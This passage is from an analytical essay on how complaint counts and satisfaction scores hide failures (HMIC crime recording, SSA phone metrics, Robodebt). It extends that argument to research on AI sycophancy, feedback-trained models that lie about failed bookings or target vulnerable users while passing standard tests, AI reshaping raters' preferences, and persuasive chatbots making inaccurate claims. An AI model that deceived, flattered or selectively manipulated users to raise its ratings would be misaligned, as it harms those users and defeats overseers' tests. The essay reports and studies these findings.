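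The sworn statement is meant to deter false accusations, which can damage an officer's career. Ba estimates that dropping the requirement would increase investigations of failures to help by 38% and of serious allegations by 5%, but that investigators would uphold a smaller share of the serious ones. The city could have kept both the oath and easy access by letting investigators travel to the complainant, as they could before 2011.

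### Crimes the police did not record

A complaint can also disappear after it reaches the authorities. Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary (HMIC) tested for this in all 43 police forces in England and Wales by comparing what people had reported with what police had recorded. The audit covered the year to October 2013 and examined over 8,000 reports of crime, according to HMIC's *Victims let down by poor crime-recording*.

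Police failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year, according to HMIC's *Crime Recording* (2014). The share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence. Police can also cancel a recorded crime if new evidence shows that no crime took place. The inspectors reviewed 3,246 of these decisions and judged 664 of them wrong, including more than 200 about rape. In over 800 cases they found no evidence that anyone had told the victim, who could have gone on believing that police were investigating.

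The samples were large enough for a national estimate but too small to rank individual forces reliably. The true national figure may be higher than 19%, because the inspectors looked mainly where they expected to find crimes and could have missed some in other records, such as those on anti-social behaviour.

HMIC looked for dishonest manipulation and found relatively little hard evidence of it, although some forces accepted that pressure to perform had affected their recording in the past. The inspectors mainly blamed poor supervision and officers' ignorance of the rules. Records can evidently omit a fifth of cases without much deliberate cheating. Police representatives replied that recording had improved since the study, according to BBC News' *Police fail to record one in five of all crimes*.

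If they were right, the improvement would have made the crime figures look worse. Suppose people report the same number of crimes but police record 95% of them instead of 81%. Recorded crime then rises by 17%, and a chief constable judged on that number is penalised for recording crime honestly.

### Automated calls and Social Security's phone figures

Automation can lower a complaint count at every stage. A chat program can log a contact as resolved when the person closes the window, an online form may have no category for what went wrong, and an appeal can receive a standard reply that no official has read.

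Auditors have examined in detail the large automated national phone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits. The phone line's figures cover calls rather than complaints, but people who cannot get through cannot report a missing payment. The agency's inspector general published *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* in December 2025, after Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned how long callers really waited.

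The line received 93.5 million calls in the 2025 fiscal year, according to SSA OIG's *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025). Automation handled about 35 million and employees about 33 million. About 25 million more ended without service because callers hung up, missed a callback, heard a busy message, or were still waiting for a callback when the day ended. SSA cancels those pending callbacks instead of making them the next morning.

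The agency's main published measure, average speed of answer, leaves out the waits of those 25 million callers. It also counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Employees answered 9.3 million callers who stayed on hold, for an average of 59 minutes according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025), and called back 23.8 million others. If the callbacks count as zero, the average is

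(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) / 33.1 ≈ 17 minutes

which is close to the 15.9 minutes that Nextgov gives as the published figure. The callbacks actually took 109 minutes on average. Including that time gives

(9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 109) / 33.1 ≈ 95 minutes

Waiting at home for a callback is much less unpleasant than listening to hold music, so the Social Security Administration has good reason to measure the two separately. But in July 2025 it removed callback wait times and several other measures from its website. Commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency made the change to avoid discouraging people from calling.

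The auditors nonetheless concluded that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved, and the Social Security Administration's *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025) emphasised those conclusions. Even the less flattering measures improved. Between October 2024 and September 2025, average time on hold fell from 51 minutes to 19, and the wait for a callback fell from 109 minutes to 62. Phone service may have improved partly by making service worse for people visiting local offices, because from July about 1,000 employees from those offices answered the national line each day. The auditors did not examine the effect on the offices.

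Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in 2024 and 2.9 million a month in 2025. One feature is a chatbot that answers 74 common questions, which is little use to callers with other questions. According to SSA OIG, a call counts as abandoned in the automated system if the caller hangs up without giving a response or completing a task. Someone who asks a question, gets a useless answer and hangs up may therefore count as served.

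The satisfaction data would not reveal the mistake. Among callers who answered a survey after speaking to an employee, 87% said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers who dealt only with the automated system did not get that survey and had to find a feedback form on the website.

SSA has since reported an average speed of answer of 5.6 minutes for fiscal year 2026, with call routing and automation handling 40% of calls (*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). The agency also says it processes initial disability claims 40 days faster than in 2024, which would be a real gain for claimants regardless of the phone figures. The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* reports that Democratic lawmakers and consumer groups doubt the agency's account. The 2025 audit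 cannot settle that dispute, although SSA OIG's *SSA Major Management and Performance Challenges in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) still listed telephone service among the areas SSA needs to improve. A better test would be to call back a random sample of people whose calls automation had "handled" and ask whether they got what they needed.

*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) looks for a similar pattern across countries. Between 2016 and 2024, countries with more capable and more digitised administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that such administrations absorb errors internally before the public can see them. Another possible explanation is that they make fewer errors. The data contain only failures that became public, so they fit both explanations.

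### Robodebt

Australia's government cited a low complaint rate in defence of a policy that turned out to be unlawful. Its welfare agency had long compared the income people declared with tax records, and staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand, according to the Royal Commission overview reproduced by barnoldlaw (2023). From 2015 the government automated these checks in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The system took a person's annual income from the tax office and divided it evenly across 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight.

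Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. The system would bill her for benefits she was entitled to, unless she could prove what she had earned, perhaps with payslips from years before.

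In *Centrelink Debt* in January 2017, the social services minister, Christian Porter, called the scheme a success because 169,000 completed reviews had produced only 276 complaints, a rate of 0.16%. He also took it as a good sign that 80% of the reviews had ended in a debt. But the system could raise a debt when people did not answer its letters, so their silence counted in the scheme's favour both as confirmation of the debt and as the absence of a complaint.

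The New Daily's *Centrelink debt system a ‘success’* (2017) quotes another defence, that only 1.6% of people with a debt notice asked for a formal review, about the same as under the old manual system. But if more of the debts were wrong than before, a similar review rate would mean that people were challenging a smaller share of the wrong ones.

Some people appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. The Royal Commission counted 424 cases in which the tribunal had rejected income averaging, according to a minister's remarks in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. The department neither appealed against these decisions nor accepted their reasoning. According to the Canberra Times, an appeal would have taken the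 cases to the tribunal's second tier, where the findings would have become public.

The manager of the department's appeals branch told the commission that she had not read the key ruling. According to The New Daily (2023), she said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal makes each year, though that comes to about 33 per person.

A recipient who won at the tribunal could get her own debt changed, so she had some power to contest it, but her win did not help the next person who got a letter. Carney told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal dealt with only 5 in every 10,000 of the unlawful debts, and that many recipients were poor, ill or disabled.

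The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies. A former senior official told the commission that a dramatic jump in complaints had triggered an Ombudsman investigation, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). But The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023) reports that the department withheld documents flagging the scheme's potential illegality. In a 2017 report, which Gizmodo quotes, the Ombudsman criticised the department's explanations and service but accepted that the debts were accurate on the information it had. The government then used the report to defend the scheme. Clearer letters and a quicker helpline might have pleased recipients, but they would not have made the debts lawful.

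The department carried out about 220,000 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, according to figures from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Roughly four fifths came after the heavy public criticism of late 2016. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled the debts based on averaging, and LSJ puts the reimbursements at more than A$720 million. Unlike the tribunal's separate decisions, the class action put a total cost on the policy.

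The commissioner, quoted in APRA (2024), found it "disheartening" that the Ombudsman's office, the tribunal and two other watchdogs had not hindered the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that the tribunal's successor publish important first-tier decisions, that departments bring such decisions to senior officials' attention, and that agencies have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. In March 2026 the national anti-corruption commission (NACC, 2026) found that two of six people referred to it over the scheme had engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

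### When more complaints are good news

Complaints about the scheme looked negligible to Porter, who compared them with the number of letters sent, but alarming to the Ombudsman's office, which compared them with the number it usually received. The Ombudsman's comparison was better. Whatever normally keeps people from complaining had probably not changed much in a few months, so a sudden jump in complaints most likely meant more problems.

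A rise in complaints can also mean that people find it easier to be heard. Bostonians sent more repair requests after the city began showing them photographs of finished work, which is not evidence that the pavements had got worse. The Week's *Police not recording one in five crimes, claims watchdog* quotes a similar response to the inspectors' early findings on recorded crime, that an increase caused by better recording or more reporting is welcome.

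Some organisations do learn from unwelcome figures. HMIC reports that recording improved rapidly in Kent and Merseyside once police leaders there understood how bad it was. SSA says it reads transcripts of calls, including automated ones, to find problems and improve its answers.

Rewarding agencies for receiving more complaints would not work either, because staff could log trivial grievances, much as postal employees logged mail pickups as service requests. It is safer to set no target for the number of complaints and to publish other figures beside it.

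### Figures to publish beside the count

| Companion figure | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| A random survey asking people whether they had a problem and whether they reported it | Problems that never became complaints |
| Complaints started and complaints completed | People who gave up partway, as in Chicago |
| Contacts that ended without service | People who could not get through, as at SSA |
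| An outside check of original reports against the agency's records | Complaints that staff heard but did not record, as in England and Wales |
| Repeat contacts about the same problem | Cases that the agency closed without solving |
| Appeals the agency lost, and what it changed afterwards | Rulings that the agency ignored, as with Robodebt |

The random survey is the most useful of these because it estimates the number of problems directly. England and Wales already publish one for crime alongside the police figures. Suppose the benefits office has 20,000 clients and an outside body asks 1,000 randomly chosen clients whether the office made a mistake in their case. If 75 say yes, the office made about 1,500 mistakes, with a margin of error of roughly 300. The 150 complaints it received would represent only about a tenth of its mistakes, and the fall from 200 complaints would be a bad sign.

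A survey still misses mistakes that clients do not recognise, and some Australians who received a Robodebt letter presumably assumed that they owed the money. An outside inspection of randomly chosen cases would help here too. Comparing a few hundred debts with people's payslips would have exposed the fault in income averaging, even if nobody had complained.

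## Experiments on AI systems trained to win approval

People may rate an office highly if they have not noticed its mistake. AI companies have a similar problem because they train chatbots partly on people's ratings of the answers. This training can make a chatbot sycophantic, telling users what pleases them at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests.

### How ratings train a language model

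A company starts with a base model, which has learned to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and trains it to imitate examples of good answers. The company then shows people pairs of answers and asks which they prefer. It uses their choices to build a second program, called a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a new answer. In the last stage, called reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely.

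People can choose between two answers without knowing which is correct. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 such choices from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. People tended to prefer truthful answers, but also answers that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was consistently among the best predictors of their choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

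Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose that people choosing between two otherwise equal answers pick the agreeable one 56% of the time. A standard preference model will score it higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24. Developers usually also penalise the language model for moving far from where it started, and β is the strength of that penalty. The best balance between score and penalty multiplies the original odds of the agreeable answer by

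exp(0.24/β)

If β is 0.1 and the model originally gave each answer half the time, it will end up giving the agreeable one about 92% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five of the AI assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on replies to users who believed one of 266 misconceptions. The model rated a convincing reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still favored the agreeable reply 45% of the time. This was a demanding test, because the researchers had picked each agreeable reply as the best of 4,096 attempts.

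Experiments on Claude 2 give mixed evidence on whether ratings cause sycophancy. Two forms of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In another test, using the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two forms of sycophancy.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

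OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not compare the same update with and without the ratings, so the ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy but have not been shown to be its only cause.

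OpenAI's decision to release the update is at least as relevant to governments. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision. A ministry that piloted a benefits chatbot and judged it mainly by claimants' ratings could easily make the same mistake.

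### Why users rate flattery highly

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested users' reactions to flattery directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people in the United States each recalled a real conflict, such as one over excluding someone, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to treat what the person had done as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

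People who got the approving version trusted it more, rated its answers 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

These figures compare approval with outright disapproval, so they may exaggerate how much people prefer flattery to balanced advice. Someone who is scolded after describing an ambiguous quarrel has good reason to give a low rating. The researchers considered a neutral version, but found that people often read neutral answers as approval. Some participants may also have been right about their quarrel, in which case the chatbot's agreement did them no harm.

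Other experiments partly address that last objection. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in the version published in *Science*, report two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Participants still preferred replies that took their side. Some were told that a person had written the reply, and others that an AI had. Participants rated replies lower when they were labelled as AI, but the label did not reduce the effect of flattery on their judgement.

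In the chatbot experiment, people called the approving version "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. A survey asking claimants whether an adviser was impartial might therefore miss flattery.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models between March and August 2025. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Some models released since then are better. Anthropic describes its Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6.

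Sycophancy has not gone away, though. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. On this evidence, a chatbot that advises claimants on whether a refusal was fair could be more of a concern than one that tells them whether a form has arrived, which might be fairly safe.

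The 51% and 9% figures measure different things, so they do not show a fall. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers measure sycophancy and points out that the research does not evaluate how people perceive the answers.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* provides the best recent evidence on where sycophancy comes from. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models at different stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer because a user objected, but every version with later training sometimes did. When the objection named a different answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This form of sycophancy therefore does not simply come from the text that base models learn from. Ratings may not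 be the only cause, though, because later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences.

### Training a model on simulated users

Paid raters usually judge conversations between a chatbot and somebody else. When a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings instead, the chatbot can learn which kinds of people reward which kinds of answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how a model behaves when it can learn this.

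The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like the highly rated ones and fewer like the low-rated ones. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

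The experiments used four kinds of conversation. In one, a therapy-like chat, simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them and sometimes gave practical advice on how to do it. In another, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. In a third, users raised political topics, and the model learned to agree with them, however extreme their views.

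The fourth setting was a booking service with faulty software. The user could not see that a booking had failed and tended to give a low rating if the chatbot said so. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from taking the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour, which is especially unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two groups. Most users' descriptions suggested they were independent, and these users rewarded good advice. The others seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. Even when this second group was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them to harm themselves or others while giving appropriate advice to the vast majority. This happened even when the descriptions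 didn't call anyone gullible.

Training would favour a model that gives harmful encouragement only to the users who reward it. Suppose 98 of 100 users reward honest advice and two reward harmful encouragement. A model that gives everyone honest advice pleases 98, while one that encourages everyone pleases two. A model that can tell the groups apart pleases all 100. Its approval rate is only two percentage points higher than the honest model's, so a manager watching the average would see a small, welcome improvement.

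Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Mixing safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting only a little but improved the model's results on the standard tests. An official who relied on those tests might have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers also used another AI system to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in the booking service. The model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to discourage people from booking instead, which was harder to detect.

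The booking experiment is the most worrying one for public services. Suppose a benefits chatbot fails to file a woman's appeal. It would probably get a better rating that day by telling her that it had. If auditors then removed such lies from the training data, the chatbot could learn to suggest that her case was not worth appealing. Either way, she would lose her chance to contest the decision, and the office's satisfaction score might go up.

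An inspector who read only the model's reasoning might miss the problem. When the researchers had the model write out private reasoning before it replied, it nearly always described the harmful advice there as being for the user's own good. This does not prove that the model intended to deceive anyone, since written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The main weakness of these experiments is that the users were simulated. The researchers designed them to reward harmful behaviour, so the results show how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how many real people would give them. The researchers argue that a small minority would be enough for a model to learn the behaviour. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. That supports the general mechanism, though the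 stakes were much lower. The models in the simulated experiments were also small and are now old, although larger ones with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly.

### When an AI system can change the person who rates it

A chatbot can also raise its ratings by changing what people like. Most AI training methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when preferences change.

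In their model, *s* is the situation at a given step, *a* is the AI system's action, and θ is the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person's state of mind determines the reward, R, that each action gets. An action can change both the situation and the person's state of mind at the next step. If the person rates every action at the time it happens, the system does best by maximising the expected value of

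R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + … + R(s_H₋₁, a_H₋₁, s_H; θ_H₋₁)

where H is the number of steps that count. An early action affects this sum through its own rating and through its effect on who does the later ratings. A system can therefore get a high total by turning the person into someone easier to please.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. A recommendation system can show him one or leave him alone. If it shows him one, he gives it −100, but he also becomes a believer who gives +100 to every later one. If leaving him alone scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories for H steps scores

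−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

This is positive whenever H is greater than 2, so the system does best by making Bob a conspiracy theorist, even though Bob would never have agreed to it at the start.

A more general proof covers cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will make the change. It will do so even if the change initially reduces its reward, because a small permanent gain eventually outweighs any one-off loss.

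The same could be true of expectations about public services. Suppose a government spends a year telling people that three-month waits are normal. This annoys them and lowers satisfaction by 10 points that year, but satisfaction is 3 points higher in every later year because people expect less. Over a four-year term, the 9 points gained do not make up for the 10 lost, so the campaign is not worthwhile. Over ten years, the net gain is 17 points, even if waits are no shorter. This would be preference shaping, unlike the adaptive preferences that people form on their own.

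A government could not avoid the problem just by making its software plan less far ahead. Carroll and colleagues also describe a system that shows people misleading headlines because they get clicks today, although they reduce trust later. A system that planned further ahead would avoid those headlines.

It is also not obvious whose preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. A system that goes by people's original preferences may keep them from changing their minds for good reasons, while going by their final preferences gives it even more incentive to manipulate them. A stricter rule allows only what every version of the person would prefer to having no system at all. In Bob's case, that rule only allows the system to leave him alone.

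The theorem describes the best strategy, which a real system may not find. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and did not produce much more harm than training over one or two. People's standards may also be hard to change, as James's experiment suggested, so a government that told people three-month waits were normal might annoy them in the first year without raising their satisfaction later.

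### Political persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how far a chatbot can move people's opinions. The experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Most participants talked to a model instructed to persuade them of a particular view, and reported their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

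In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Leading commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points of persuasion on average.

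The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Conversations with this combination contained an average of 22.1 factual claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. Someone talking to the most persuasive version would therefore hear about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9.

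Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. The inaccuracy itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The drop in accuracy fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of unmeasured work, since the reward model scored changes of opinion, not accuracy.

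Tailoring arguments to each person added only 0.43 points. Engel expects officials to use AI for this, but these results suggest they would gain more from a chatbot that gave everyone many facts, some of them wrong.

Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, so participants were not just being polite to the chatbot. But they were paid, and few people would choose to spend nine minutes discussing policy with a chatbot on a government website. The experiments also measured opinions on political issues, and people's opinions on rail fares may be easier to change than their approval of a government they have lived under for years. AI has probably become more persuasive since then, and a newer paper states its main finding in its title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

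### How far the comparison with a state holds

None of these experiments tested a government system, so applying their results to a state means arguing by analogy. The analogy is good in two respects.

A government that tuned its services to satisfaction scores would, like the chatbots, be rewarded by the people it served, and it would control much of what they knew when they rated it. A benefits claimant usually cannot see how an official reached a decision, just as the simulated traveller could not see that the booking had failed. A state has more of this control than a chatbot company, because it also keeps the official records and publishes the waiting times.

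States usually get feedback much more slowly. A minister may wait months for survey results and still not know which of several changes caused them. A hotline that uses AI could learn faster. Williams and colleagues used about 128,000 different opening situations across their experiments. Beijing's hotline handles about that many requests in two days, at roughly 68,000 a day, though not all of them lead to a rating.

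A state also acts through many officials, who have different aims and can object, delay or talk to a journalist. A clerk might refuse to falsely tell a claimant that her appeal has been filed. If every office used the same chatbot, one update could change how all of them treated claimants without any clerk's agreement. Even when people notice a problem, their concerns may not be acted on. OpenAI released GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

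Courts can protect people whose mistreatment doesn't show up in an average satisfaction score. If a chatbot misled 2% of claimants, a judge could rule for one of them however satisfied the other 98% were. But the people such a system learned to target might be among the least likely to realise they had a case. The Robodebt rulings also show that a government can lose individual cases for years without changing its policy.

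A free press can expose a problem that many people experience. An update to GPT-4o made it flatter users so obviously that it caused a public backlash, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Manipulation that targeted only some users would be much harder for journalists to find, because most people who tested the system would get good answers. Journalists would need victims to come forward, or access to the system's records.

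Voters can remove a government even if its satisfaction scores are excellent, whereas chatbot users can switch to another company but cannot dismiss the managers who decided what to reward. A government could try to influence votes with the same persuasive systems, but in a fair election its opponents can answer its claims and use AI themselves. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, participants heard from only one side.

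## Experiments on how citizens judge AI in government

Researchers have also asked people how they would judge a government that used AI to check their tax returns or decide their benefits. Most of these studies use vignettes, short descriptions of an invented situation that people read before answering questions. Researchers randomly assign each person a version of the description, so differences in the answers show the effect of changing it.

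### Trust and lost control in a British experiment

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran an experiment with 1,201 people in the United Kingdom. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance so they could not later pick the comparison that looked best. Each person read three texts in random order, on tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Each text came in one of five versions.

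In the human version, officials or judges did the work themselves. In the benefits version, an AI system did it faster and more consistently. The other three versions repeated this praise and added one problem:

- **Dependency:** officials had come to rely on the AI so heavily that they could hardly check its decisions or manage without it.
- **Contestability:** people could hardly challenge its decisions in practice.
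- **Assessability:** nobody outside the company that made it knew how it reached them.

After each text, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with two statements about trust in government and two about losing control over its decisions.

| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
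| AI, benefits and poor contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and poor assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

People who read only about the benefits of AI trusted the government more than those who read about human officials, but they also felt they had lost more control. A government that tracked only trust would have counted this as a success despite the perceived loss of control.

Each added problem lowered trust below the level for the human version and greatly increased the sense of lost control. Between 66% and 71% of people who read about one of the problems wanted the state to use less AI.

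The researchers say their main comparisons hold in all three areas, but their separate figures for welfare are less uniform. The benefits version raised trust by 0.67 points in welfare, more than in tax or bail. It raised the sense of lost control by 0.23 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). People who read that claimants could hardly challenge the AI's decisions trusted the government 0.20 points less than people who read about human officials, which was also not a significant difference, but their sense of lost control was 1.14 points higher. Trust scores might therefore barely change if a welfare office replaced its slow staff with a fast system that claimants could hardly challenge.

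### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues base their experiment on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study what happens when someone delegates work they cannot fully observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of an employee with several tasks belongs to the same theory. Wuttke and colleagues apply the theory to citizens and officials who delegate work to an AI system, and they fear a "failure by success". In this scenario, a government adopts AI because it is faster, then uses it more widely because people like the result. The staff who could have checked the AI's decisions leave, and appeals become a formality. People eventually notice and lose trust in a system that the government can no longer easily abandon.

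The experiment tests the beginning and end of this argument. It shows that people like the benefits and dislike the problems when they read about them. It cannot show that success leads governments to dismiss their experts, or that the public eventually finds out, because the researchers compared reactions to different texts at one time rather than following a country over several years.

If people find out about the problems, the government can at least see from their falling trust that something is wrong. People would be worse off if the problems stayed hidden, because their answers might then stay close to those of people who had read only about the benefits.

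### Why the trust result is weaker than it looks

The human version is an unflattering baseline. In the tax text, officials find routine checks tedious, make mistakes and sometimes pay refunds late, while the AI in the benefits version has no faults. One of the trust statements was that the government can "make quick and good decisions". People who had just read about faster refunds had good reason to agree, and an office that sped up refunds by hiring more staff might have gained just as much trust.

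This baseline makes the finding about control more convincing, because people felt more in control with error-prone officials than with a faultless AI. The much larger effects of the three problems are harder to interpret. The tax text about poor contestability describes decisions by an "anonymous machine", and one of the statements about control mentions "anonymous forces beyond my control", so some people may have repeated what they had read.

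The experiment also did not test human officials whose decisions were hard to challenge. People might have disliked that just as much, which would mean they objected to the lack of an appeal rather than to AI. The experiment did not test AI combined with a well-run appeals office either, though such an office might have reassured them.

The participants came from Prolific, an online panel, and typically spent six and a half minutes on the survey. The researchers matched them to the British population on sex, age and politics, but people who take surveys online may be unusually comfortable with computers. Pettit's account of legitimacy requires actual control, which nobody in the experiment gained or lost. Wuttke and colleagues have published their questionnaire, data and code, so another team could repeat the experiment with fairer texts.

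### When people do not know that AI is involved

Unlike the British participants, who knew when they were reading about AI, those in Zhang and Nie's Chinese study of reworded government replies did not know that AI was involved. The replies came from 20 real exchanges on the Local Leaders Message Board, a national website where people write to local officials. Each of the 220 citizens rated six replies from 1 to 5, three in their original wording and three that GPT-4o had rewritten.

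After adjustment for differences between the participants, the rewritten replies scored 0.34 points higher on politeness, 0.28 on satisfaction with the content, 0.27 on trust and 0.10 on clarity. Satisfaction with the content rose more than clarity did, even though the AI was supposed to change only the language. The politer tone may have improved people's opinion of the substance.

Another explanation is that the AI changed the substance of the replies. It was instructed to reassure people where appropriate, by outlining the steps officials were taking or setting clear expectations. A reply that seems to promise an inspection will please people more than one that doesn't, but a rating given right after reading it cannot show whether the inspection took place.

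The participants were also judging replies to someone else's problem, and about 73% were 35 or younger and 88% had a university degree. They may have reacted differently from an elderly villager waiting for a pension. The trust question, like the one in American federal surveys, asked about a change in trust rather than its level.

The paper's simpler comparisons, by type of message, need more caution because the paper reports a difference in clarity of only 0.02 points as highly significant, which is implausible with so few ratings. In these comparisons, the 214 civil servants thought complaints needed less empathy once AI had softened them, with the average falling from 3.50 to 3.24. Across all types of message, the adjusted fall was only 0.11 points and not statistically significant, so it is too early to say that softened complaints get less sympathy. A government that offered to rewrite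 people's complaints should still check whether they do.

In both countries, AI improved ratings whether or not people knew about it. But wherever telling people about the AI lowered their ratings, an agency judged by its satisfaction score would have a reason to hide it, and people cannot object to an automated decision if they think a human made it.

### Would people appeal?

A sense of lost control might lead people to give up or to fight back. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested this for RAND, an American research organisation, by surveying 5,000 people in the United States. In one of the survey's two scenarios, either a human or an algorithm wrongly refused someone unemployment benefits. About 70% of those who read about the algorithm thought the process was unfair, compared with 42% of those who read about the human.

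Among the people who thought it unfair, 87.2% said they would be likely to complain or appeal against the algorithm's decision and 79.8% against the human's. This comparison is awkward because many people objected only when an algorithm made the decision, so the two groups may differ in other ways. A simple calculation avoids the problem by including everyone who read each version:

algorithm: 0.70 × 87.2% ≈ 61%

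human: 0.415 × 79.8% ≈ 33%

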